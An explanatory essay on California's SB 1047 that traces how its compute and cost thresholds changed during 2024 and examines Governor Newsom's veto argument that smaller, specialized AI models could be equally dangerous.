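# Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 and the objection that smaller AI models can be more dangerous

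## Training compute as a legal trigger, and how a California veto works

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest and most expensive AI models. It covered models based on how much computation was used to train them and what that computation cost. Both houses of the state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a test of size and cost could give the public false assurance, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed another AI safety law, SB 53, which kept the same computation threshold and added a test of the developer's revenue.

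### What 10^26 operations amounts to

To train an AI model, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit the training data better. A single arithmetic step in this process, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole of training, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. A compute threshold is a legal rule that applies once training compute passes a stated number.

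SB 1047 set its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates this scale with the Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI developers used in the early 2020s. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^26 would take one chip about ten thousand years, or ten thousand chips about one year. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely work at their full rated speed.

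Heim and Koessler estimated that such a run would cost about $70 million. They assumed that the developer rents Nvidia's later H100 chips at $1.80 an hour, which they call a rather optimistic rate, and they left out salaries and all computing other than the final large run. The law firm Foley gave a figure of $100 million when it explained SB 1047 to its clients in 2024.

No developer was known to have trained a model on this scale when legislators were debating the bill, but legislators had reason to expect such models soon. Foley gave Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations, as the largest training run up to then, and expected developers to cross 10^26 within a year. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold every year since 2010, a pace at which a developer at half the threshold would reach it in six months. According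 to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), no known model had crossed the threshold as of early 2025.

### Why lawmakers turned to compute

Training compute is one of the few criteria that a company can apply before a model exists, which is what a legislator needs to require safety checks before release. A developer can estimate it from the planned design and the amount of data, and has reason to estimate carefully because tens of millions of dollars are at stake. Once training ends, the developer can easily count the operations, and the cloud company that supplied the chips can check the count without seeing how the model works. Compute has also correlated with general capability. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows, and models with smaller errors have tended to perform better across many tasks.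 A developer with a given set of techniques therefore can't stay below a compute threshold without getting a weaker model. Small firms and university laboratories seldom have the money to reach the threshold.

Heim and Koessler, who defend the use of compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk," because compute correlates imperfectly with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. They would use it as an initial filter to select models for closer review, and tests of what each model can do would then determine which safeguards it needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats thresholds of compute, capability and risk as tools with separate functions that can't replace one another. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Discrimination by hiring software, for instance, arises from how an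 employer uses a model, whatever its size, and they would regulate that use. The harm done when a threshold misses a dangerous model therefore depends largely on whether other rules cover the models below it, since those models go unexamined if the threshold is the only rule.

### Where the number came from

President Joe Biden introduced the 10^26 figure into American policy with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models," which are roughly defined as broadly capable models that could perform well at tasks that threaten public safety or national security. A company had to report its current and planned training runs, who possessed the model's weights, how the company protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke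 dangerous behavior from a model. Companies did not need a license to train, and section 4.2 set no safety standard that a model had to meet.

Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A companion rule covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

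President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The order's compute threshold remains in state law because the drafters of SB 1047 adopted it and SB 53 kept it.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of that size costs about $7 million. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. The Biden order required considerably less of companies above its higher threshold.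 Heim and Koessler suggest that, all else equal, higher thresholds should carry stricter duties. The American and European regimes did the reverse, though Heim and Koessler judged both largely sound.

### Ways around a threshold, and ways for it to miss

Fine-tuning is one of three practices that complicate any count of operations. It is the further training of an existing model on additional data, as when a company trains a general language model on a few thousand legal contracts. Heim and Koessler found that it usually adds about 1 percent to the original compute, and they would leave it out of the count, partly because many firms may each modify the same model many times. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run, including fine-tuning, can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. The recitals to the EU's AI Act, explanatory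 notes that accompany its articles, suggest counting fine-tuning toward the total.

Distillation is the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a start-up might collect a large model's worked solutions to mathematics problems and train a small model to produce similar ones. The small model benefits from the large model's training, but its own training compute need not include the operations used to train the large model.

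An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify. For example, a user who downloads one of Meta's Llama models can fine-tune it on a private computer, and Meta cannot take the copy back.

Lawyers call a rule underinclusive when it leaves out cases it should reach and overinclusive when it takes in cases it should not. If a city inspects for fire safety only in buildings of more than ten floors, its rule is underinclusive because it skips a crowded single-story nightclub, and overinclusive because it sends inspectors to a nearly empty tower. In his remark about smaller models, Newsom was objecting that SB 1047 was underinclusive.

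Any threshold will produce some errors of this kind. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare it to a speed limit, where nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour. They worry more that a fixed number will become outdated. Better training techniques and distillation may produce models below the threshold that deserve attention, while regulators may learn at the same time that many models above it are harmless. Falling computing prices also change which companies a threshold covers. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. If that pace held, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about half as much by 2026, and a rule meant for large companies would start to cover smaller ones. For this reason, Heim and Koessler think it unclear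 whether a regulator should raise or lower a threshold over time.

### How a bill dies in Sacramento

California's legislature has an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40. A bill that passes both houses goes to the governor. Under Article IV, section 10 of the state constitution (Justia, *California Constitution*), he may sign the bill or veto it by returning it, "with any objections," to the house where it began. If he does neither before his deadline, the bill becomes law without his signature.

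The governor usually has twelve days to act on a bill, but the constitution allows more time for the many bills that the legislature passes in a rush at the end of the session. In an even-numbered year, he has until 30 September to act on bills that the legislature passed before 1 September and that are still on his desk on that date. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 one day before this deadline. In an odd-numbered year, when the legislature breaks for a recess in the middle of its two-year session, he has 30 days from the start of the recess. That rule applied to SB 53.

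California's constitution lets the governor reduce or strike individual spending items in a bill while approving the rest, but he can't change its other provisions. A governor who liked SB 1047's safety duties but disliked its threshold could not sign one without the other.

When the governor vetoes a bill, he returns it with his objections, known as the veto message. The house of origin enters them in its journal, and they become the official record of his reasons. Section 10 does not require him to give all his reasons or rank them, so people can argue for years about whether a message shows what moved him. CalMatters (2024), a nonprofit news organization that covers state government, cited a tally by the lobbyist Chris Micheli in which Newsom rejected 30 percent of the year's vetoed bills over their cost, 27 percent over policy disagreements, and 22 percent as unnecessary or an intrusion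 on other agencies or local governments.

The legislature can override a veto if two-thirds of the members of each house vote for the bill again, which takes at least 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files* explains that each house decides whether to take up a veto, and in practice neither does. In 2024 Newsom vetoed 189 of the 1,206 bills that reached him. The legislature overrode none of these vetoes, although 170 of the bills had passed both houses by more than two-thirds. According to *Data on California Veto Overrides* (Micheli, 2024), the legislature last overrode the veto of a whole bill in July 1979, when it restored a measure restricting insurance sales by bank holding companies. Its last override of any kind, on a single item of spending, was in February 1980. Dayen (2023) calculated in *The American Prospect* that governors had issued more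 than 8,700 vetoes between then and October 2023, and that the legislature had overridden none of them.

The political scientists CalMatters interviewed attributed legislators' reluctance to override vetoes to self-protection. Dan Schnur pointed out that a governor who has been overridden tends to veto more of legislators' bills afterward. Thad Kousser suggested that some members are glad to let the governor kill a bill they would rather not vote against. On 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom vetoed another bill by its author, Senator Scott Wiener, on licensing companies that negotiate drug prices for insurers. It had passed the Assembly 70 to 0 and the Senate 38 to 2. Wiener called the veto "deeply bad" but did not call for an override, saying that in the Capitol "veto overrides just don't happen." A veto is therefore in effect final, and the realistic course for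 a bill's supporters is to return in a later year with a bill that this governor or the next one will sign.

### Chronology

- February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047, which the Senate passes on 21 May and the Assembly in late August.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a law that tech industry lobbying had weakened, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.
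- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, a year ahead of New York's comparable law, as Tam notes in *United States*.
- November to December 2026: Newsom proposes mandatory state safety standards and an emergency shutdown power in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026); legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

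## How SB 1047 set its threshold, February to September 2024

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Senator Wiener first introduced it on 7 February, defined a "covered model" by either computation or capability. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on the benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers use to compare leading models. A model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability also counted. A developer who matched a 10^26 model with less computation would therefore have had the same duties as one who used the full amount.

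Legislators amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The amendments replaced the performance test with a minimum cost.

### Why Wiener chose so high a number

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quotes Wiener's explanation of the threshold. He argued that average performance rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models then had used about 10^25 operations. Developers and outside auditors had tested them and found no hazardous capabilities, but had seen warning signs that much larger models might have some. He wanted developers to begin testing at 10^26 because nobody could rule out danger at that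 scale.

The threshold was the limit of what anyone had tested, not an estimate of the size at which a model becomes dangerous. The argument for it does not cover smaller models that improve later through better training methods, so the early drafts needed the performance test for those models.

A high threshold also kept small companies out. The committee's staff wrote that only a handful of entities could reach it, and the bill's opening findings mentioned access to computing for start-ups and academic researchers. Supporters made the same point in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a campaign page that put the cost of training a covered model at over $100 million. At that stage, the $100 million figure only described what such a training run would cost.

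*As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024) reported in March that no existing model met the test. Legislative staff estimated that the most advanced models were at roughly a tenth of the threshold, whereas Foley put Gemini Ultra at half of it.

### From "or" to "and"

The performance test was vague, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used. Wiener promised more clarity. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 on benchmarks of general performance. Because the comparison stayed fixed at 2024, the bill would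 have covered more models as training methods improved.

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May (Orrick, 2024). On 5 June, Wiener amended it in the Assembly. A covered model now had to exceed 10^26 operations and use computing power that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The amendment also removed the alternative test based on performance.

| Version | A new model was covered if it took | A fine-tuned copy became a new covered model if the fine-tuning took |
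|---|---|---|
| 7 February | more than 10^26 operations, or performed similarly | (no such rule) |
| 16 April | more than 10^26 operations, or enough to match a 2024 model of that size | (no such rule) |
| 5 June | more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | more than 25 percent of the original model's compute |
| 18 June, committee proposal | the same, with a compute figure that an agency could change from 2027 | at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
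| Final text, August | the same | at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |

The sharpest criticism of the June change came from Mowshowitz, who supported the bill. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* blamed industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill, and argued that a law set to strengthen over time would now weaken. If a company in 2026 trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations that matched the general performance of a 10^26 model from 2024, the April text would have required the company to test it and write a safety protocol. The June text would have imposed no duties, because the model fell below both the compute and cost thresholds.

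The dropped clause would not have fully answered the objection that smaller models can be dangerous, because it measured general performance. A model built only to design proteins would do badly on general benchmarks, so the February, April and August versions of the bill would all have excluded it. The drafters took the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order but left out the order's lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It is also uncertain whether the clause would have covered distilled models. The April wording still depended on whether the developer had used enough computing power to expect similar performance, and distillation can produce good performance with little computing power.

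The early drafts also let a developer escape most duties by showing that a covered model would perform worse on every relevant benchmark than a model already known to be harmless. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, proposed deleting this "limited duty exemption." The California Chamber of Commerce called the exemption a catch-22 because developers had to claim it before training, when there was no model to test. Staff added that it made little sense to exempt models above the threshold from a bill that assumed such models were risky. Once both provisions were removed, a model's performance no longer affected whether it was covered.

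### Who answered for a fine-tuned model

In the early drafts, a fine-tuned copy always counted as a derivative of the original model, and most of the safety duties stayed with the original developer. A company that released open weights might have been responsible for whatever others later built with them. A rule added on 5 June shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than 25 percent of the original compute. Mowshowitz, who had strongly criticized the cost floor, called this change very welcome.

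The Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, but its staff doubted that any figure of this size made sense. They cited leaked specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). That is 65 million times the roughly 200,000 tokens in 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, the point at which OpenAI said a model's behavior starts to change. The original developer would be responsible for the model's safety even after other people had modified it extensively, and staff were not sure that anyone could ensure this.

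The $10 million condition came in a later amendment. The drafters put it in the definitions of both a new covered model and a "covered model derivative," the category for lightly modified copies. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither. Fine-tuning a 10^26 model with the usual 1 percent of its original compute would cost one or two million dollars, so most fine-tuned copies would have fallen into this gap. The gap was probably a mistake. The original developer would still have had to test for the risks of later modification, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning.

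### What the $100 million floor did as computing got cheaper

The bill priced a training run at the average market price of cloud computing when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it. What the company had actually paid was irrelevant. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second throughout the run:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
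- At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the model is covered.
- Below about $1.44 per chip-hour, the run costs less than $100 million and the model is not covered.

Both inputs are assumptions, and the answer is sensitive to them. The speed is above the A100's rated 3.12 × 10^14, which implies a newer chip such as the H100. The price is a little above the $1.80 that Heim and Koessler called rather optimistic for an H100. Their estimate of $70 million for the same run implies about 7 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip, and at that speed any price under about $2.57 an hour puts the model out of scope. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave rough figures of $70 million, or $110 million for a developer who rented A100s, according to Mowshowitz. These estimates fall on both sides of the $100 million floor, so in the summer of 2024 it was unclear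 whether a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would be covered.

As computing prices fell, the effective threshold would have become the amount of computation that $100 million could buy. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $139 million run would cost $100 million after about one year. At the speed and price assumed above, $100 million bought 7 × 10^25 operations in 2024, and it would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 in 2026 and 2.7 × 10^26 in 2028. The $100 million floor would also have risen, since the bill adjusted it for inflation every year from 2026.

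The largest developers could not escape the bill this way, because the compute in leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, much faster than prices were falling. The models that would fall outside it belonged to companies a few years behind. Mowshowitz thought the practical loss might be small. He reasoned that whatever model $100 million could buy in 2026, someone else would already have trained a larger one, and the smaller model would have qualified for the exemption anyway. That is a fair answer for a model that stays on a company's own servers and has no new capabilities. It is less persuasive for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, because the safeguards on a competitor's larger model do not restrain it.

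### What an agency could change from 2027

The Assembly committee's staff recognized that a fixed compute threshold would become outdated. They thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a catastrophe, and "not unthinkable" that a later model trained with 10^25 operations could. But they also thought models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, in which case testing them all would waste the regulator's time. Their amendments therefore let a new state body revise the compute thresholds starting in 2027.

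The final, enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) gave this power to the Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the agency would have to issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for new models and for fine-tuning. A Board of Frontier Models would have to approve them. The governor would appoint five of the board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders would appoint the other four. If the agency missed the deadline, the thresholds would stay at 10^26 and 3 × 10^25.

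The agency could not change the dollar amounts. The Assembly committee's staff acknowledged that if the cost of a 10^26 run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous, the legislature would have to act. But the staff had justified the new power with the case of a 10^25 model, which would cost about $14 million on the assumptions above. The agency could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 and still not covered that model. At $2 an hour, lowering the threshold below about 7 × 10^25 would have had no further effect.

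The bill required the agency to consider federal thresholds, comments from interested parties, and the compute used to train covered models that someone had identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm. The list did not mention dangerous models below the threshold. The agency could have considered them because it also had to reflect the scientific literature in general, but the bill gave it no particular reason to.

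### What the threshold triggered

Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to fully shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests the developer would run, the safeguards it would use, and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The developer had to publish the protocol with trade secrets and security details removed, and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

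Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm." The bill defined this as:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime if a person did it;
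- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Developers could not have released a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The bill would have required them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. It would also have required cloud companies to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

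The bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nothing would go wrong. A court would consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The Attorney General could sue over violations and seek damages. If a violation caused injury, death, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For the $139 million run above, those maximums are about $14 million and $42 million.

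One provision also covered reports about models below the threshold. A developer of a covered model could not stop or punish an employee who told the authorities that any AI model, covered or not, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee harmed by a violation could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. The rule applied only to developers of covered models, so it did not protect employees of firms that made only smaller ones.

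### Objections before the veto

By April, a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce had raised the small-model objection in writing with the Senate Judiciary Committee. It argued that the threshold would be obsolete within a year and that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, because "smaller and/or less performant models can present much greater risks" than large ones. It said the bill would miss "small but malicious models" while burdening responsible developers of capable ones. The passage that staff quoted gives no example of a small model with such risks.

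The coalition's accusation that Wiener equated size with risk was an odd criticism of the April text, which still had a performance test that could cover models below 10^26. It applied much better to the bill after June, when he had dropped that test and added a floor that excluded still more models. The two halves of the complaint also call for opposite remedies. The obvious fix for a definition that was too narrow was to cover more models, but the coalition did not ask for that. On safety standards, it wanted California to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its work. Staff replied to the complaint about clarity but not to the one about small models.

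Another opponent, the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed the harms in the bill as imaginary, which is hard to reconcile with the coalition's warning about the "very real risks" of small models. Staff answered with statements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, who both supported the bill. Bengio wrote that systems "beyond a certain level of capability" needed testing. His argument supports regulating models by capability, which Wiener's first draft came closer to doing than the final text.

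### The votes

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, before it had a cost floor. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog (Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*). Because the Assembly had changed the text, the Senate voted again on 29 August. That vote was 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki.

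Opposition had grown even though the June amendments had narrowed the bill. The final Senate majority was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly majority was six votes short of the 54 needed.

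## The veto message of 29 September 2024 and its argument

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) told the Senate that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took seriously the responsibility to regulate them. He praised other AI bills from the same session as responses to "current, rapidly evolving risks," including deepfakes, threats to online privacy and disruption of the workforce. SB 1047, by contrast, concerned catastrophes that had not happened. Newsom described the central question as whether to base the threshold for regulation on the cost and number of computations behind a model, or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors."

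His criticisms of the bill came in this order:

- It covered only the largest and most expensive models, so people might believe that AI was under control when it was not. Newsom called this "a false sense of security."
- Some "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so.
- It took no account of whether a system works in a high-risk environment, helps make critical decisions or uses sensitive data.
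- It applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.
- It was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

Newsom's case rests on the bill's design. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted mandatory safety protocols and enforceable penalties for bad actors. He rejected the Chamber of Progress's claim that the harms the bill addressed were imaginary. According to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in Communications of the ACM, OpenAI had argued that Congress should deal with risks to national security. Newsom rejected that position too and wrote that California might well have to act alone.

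The sentence about smaller models also warns of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement," which only the bill could do, not a dangerous small model. Newsom was therefore making two objections in one sentence: that SB 1047 covered too little and that it might burden too much.

### From a gap in coverage to a veto

Written out in full, the argument about smaller models runs as follows:

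1. SB 1047 puts safety duties only on models above a threshold of compute and cost.
2. Some models below the threshold may become as dangerous as those above it, or more so.
3. The bill would therefore leave some dangerous models without safety duties.
4. The public would believe that the law had the danger under control.
5. A law that leaves such a gap and hides it is worse than no law.
6. The governor should therefore veto the bill.

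Newsom stated or clearly implied the first four steps. He did not state the fifth, and without it the argument shows only that the law would be incomplete, as most laws are. Supporters of the bill could accept the argument as far as the gap in coverage. Even Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk.

Newsom's comparison also assumes that the models covered by SB 1047 were dangerous. If a small model is equally dangerous, that is a reason to test it as well as the large one.

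Newsom did not define "dangerous." SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, while several of the bills he praised dealt with deepfakes and privacy. Small models can clearly cause those lesser harms, but this doesn't show that they can cause the catastrophes Wiener wanted to prevent. If Newsom meant catastrophes, he was only predicting that small models "may emerge" as dangerous, and he gave no example of a small model that might cause a catastrophe.

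### What "smaller, specialized models" could mean

Newsom may have had specialist tools in mind, such as a model trained only to design proteins or toxic chemicals. Such a tool could be dangerous in one field even if its training took a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. A legislator persuaded by this version of the objection would adopt the lower threshold for biological models from President Biden's executive order.

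Newsom may also have meant general models that catch up with larger ones. "Specialized" is an odd word for these, but his question about cost and computation fits them. A recent example was OpenAI's o1 models, released in mid-September, which work through a problem at length before answering. Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and a critic of the bill, explained in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast by Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), that o1 was roughly GPT-4 with a new ability to spend more computation on each question. It had the best benchmark scores on the market, but he thought it would have fallen below SB 1047's threshold. He suspected that the smaller version, o1-mini, was far below it.

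SB 1047's threshold counted only the operations used in training, but o1, Ball's example, gained much of its advantage from operations performed while it was answering. The performance test in Wiener's February draft could have covered such a model, but the final bill would not have.

The remaining possibility is that Newsom meant ordinary models in high-stakes settings. News reporters read him this way, explaining in a passage reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, that smaller models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records while bigger ones handle customer service. Newsom mentioned neither grids nor medical records, but his next paragraph, on high-risk environments and sensitive data, fits this reading better than the others. On this reading, a small model is dangerous only because of the job someone has given it.

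Extending SB 1047 to every model would have done little about these high-stakes uses, because a model that misreads a scan or leaks a clinic's files would seldom cause a critical harm as the bill defined it. A rule for hospitals, such as one requiring a doctor to check the model's reading, would do more.

### Too little and too much

JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) attributes the veto to over-breadth in its headline, but its first sentence reports that Newsom found the bill "insufficiently broad." Both descriptions are accurate, because he objected that the bill left out smaller models and high-stakes uses and that it burdened large models that do simple jobs.

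A rule can have both faults, but they need different fixes. If smaller models are the problem, the obvious response is to keep the duties on large models and extend them to more models, through a lower threshold or a performance test. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who also had doubts about SB 1047, told Ball that the worry about false security was, if anything, a reason to regulate all models. He found the message puzzling because Newsom was also so concerned about innovation.

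Only the complaint that the bill covered too much supports removing duties from large models, and Newsom's version of it is partly wrong about the bill. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill put safety obligations only on developers and on operators of large computing clusters. It did not regulate the functions a model was used for. A bank that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under it. The developer would have assessed the model before release, whatever its customers later did with it.

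The complaint applies to a company that trains a very large model and uses it only for something trivial. The bill would have required that company to have a safety protocol, annual audits and protection against theft. The bill's defenders can answer that it based these duties on what the model could do because a stolen or modified copy wouldn't be limited to the trivial task. Whether this justifies the expense depends on how likely theft is and how capable the model is, and Newsom discussed neither.

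Together, the two complaints make most sense as a call to replace size with some measure of actual risk, as Newsom's opening question suggests. But someone has to find out what the risks are, and SB 1047 used compute to decide which developers had to test their models. If the law ignored size, either every developer would have to test, including the universities and start-ups that the threshold spared, or a regulator would need another way to choose, which Newsom did not propose.

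### When a partial law is worse than none

SB 1047 would have made Californians less safe only if it increased the expected harm from the models it didn't cover by more than it reduced the expected harm from those it did. Suppose it would have cut the expected harm from large models by 10 percent. If the expected harm from small models as a group was equal, the law would have done net damage only if it raised that harm by more than 10 percent. If the expected harm from small models was twice as great, an increase of more than 5 percent would have been enough.

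Newsom's claim that small models may be more dangerous helps his argument, because false confidence would have to do less damage for the argument to hold, but it doesn't show that false confidence would do any damage.

One way it could do so is by making people less careful. A hospital might stop checking a small diagnostic tool because it assumed the state had done so. A state agency might drop its own work on smaller models. A jury might treat the threshold as a sign that a developer below it had been careful enough. The effect on juries seems the most plausible, since a small developer's lawyers would have a strong incentive to make that argument.

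But SB 1047 would have left other laws unchanged. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024), Scott Kohler and Ian Klaus of the Carnegie Endowment point out that ordinary tort law already requires AI developers to take reasonable care that their products don't harm others, and they describe the bill as mostly clarifying how to meet that standard. The tort duty has no compute threshold. Under the final text, the bill's duties were in addition to obligations under other laws and relieved nobody of them. A court therefore could not properly have read the bill's threshold as permission to be careless below it.

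A partial law could also do harm by crowding out a better one. Legislators might feel that they had dealt with AI safety, and companies already subject to one law could ask to be spared another. This happens in politics, but there is little sign of it in the 2024 session. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that year, according to KQED's *California Blinks*, on subjects from deepfakes to training data. SB 1047 would also have created a board and an annual rulemaking, which would have kept the subject in front of officials.

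Those 17 laws are a problem for Newsom's argument. Each covers a small part of the harm AI could do, and he praised them for dealing with "specific, known risks." If a law that covers only some risks gives people a false sense of security, a law on election deepfakes would seem to do so too. He could reply that nobody expects a deepfake law to prevent a catastrophe, but that voters might well expect it of a bill called the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. That distinction is reasonable, but it is a guess about how voters think. Newsom wrote only that the bill "could" have this effect, and cited no evidence that it would make people less careful or block later laws.

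### A stronger case for the governor

The bill's $100 million cost minimum gives Newsom a better argument than the one he made. The Government Operations Agency could change the compute threshold but not this minimum, so it could not have covered a $20 million model even if it found that the model could help with a chemical weapon. Meanwhile, the agency's yearly updates would have made the law look to the public as if it were keeping up with the technology.

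This version makes the worry about false security much more specific. The state would have set up an expert board to watch for danger and denied it the power to act on one of the most likely kinds, a problem even if hospitals and juries stayed careful. This version also gives a concrete meaning to Newsom's remark that a framework must "keep pace with the technology itself." He could have cited o1, released about two weeks earlier, as a sign that developers might soon get more capability from less training.

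If Newsom had signed SB 1047, removing its cost floor later would have taken a new bill, and every company below the floor would have had a reason to oppose that bill. Someone who thought the floor was a serious mistake could reasonably prefer to start again before companies had built their plans around it.

Supporters of the bill answered that legislatures work in steps. KQED reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic called the final version imperfect but "a promising first step." Mowshowitz quotes a comment by Michael Cohen, who suggested starting with rules for bigger models and extending them later. Kohler and Klaus report that supporters expected other bills to deal with other risks.

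This answer works well for specialist tools, which a later law could cover with a lower threshold for biology or chemistry. It also works for general models that catch up, since the legislature could remove the floor or bring back the performance test. Rules for hospitals and power companies could have gone into separate bills without conflict, because SB 1047's duties were cumulative. Meanwhile, the largest developers would have had a legal duty to test their models, rather than testing them only because they had promised to or feared a lawsuit after something went wrong.

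The stepwise argument is less persuasive to someone who thinks size is the wrong criterion altogether, since each further step would extend the mistake. It also depends on the later steps being politically possible, and the fixed floor would have made one of them harder.

### The demand for evidence

By an "empirical trajectory analysis," Newsom seems to have meant a study of how AI systems' capabilities and risks are developing, which lawmakers could use to decide what to regulate. The bill was open to criticism here because its figure of 10^26 was not based on any measured change in danger. Before the veto, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write a newsletter on the limits of AI, had argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that policymakers seemed to have settled on the number "rather arbitrarily."

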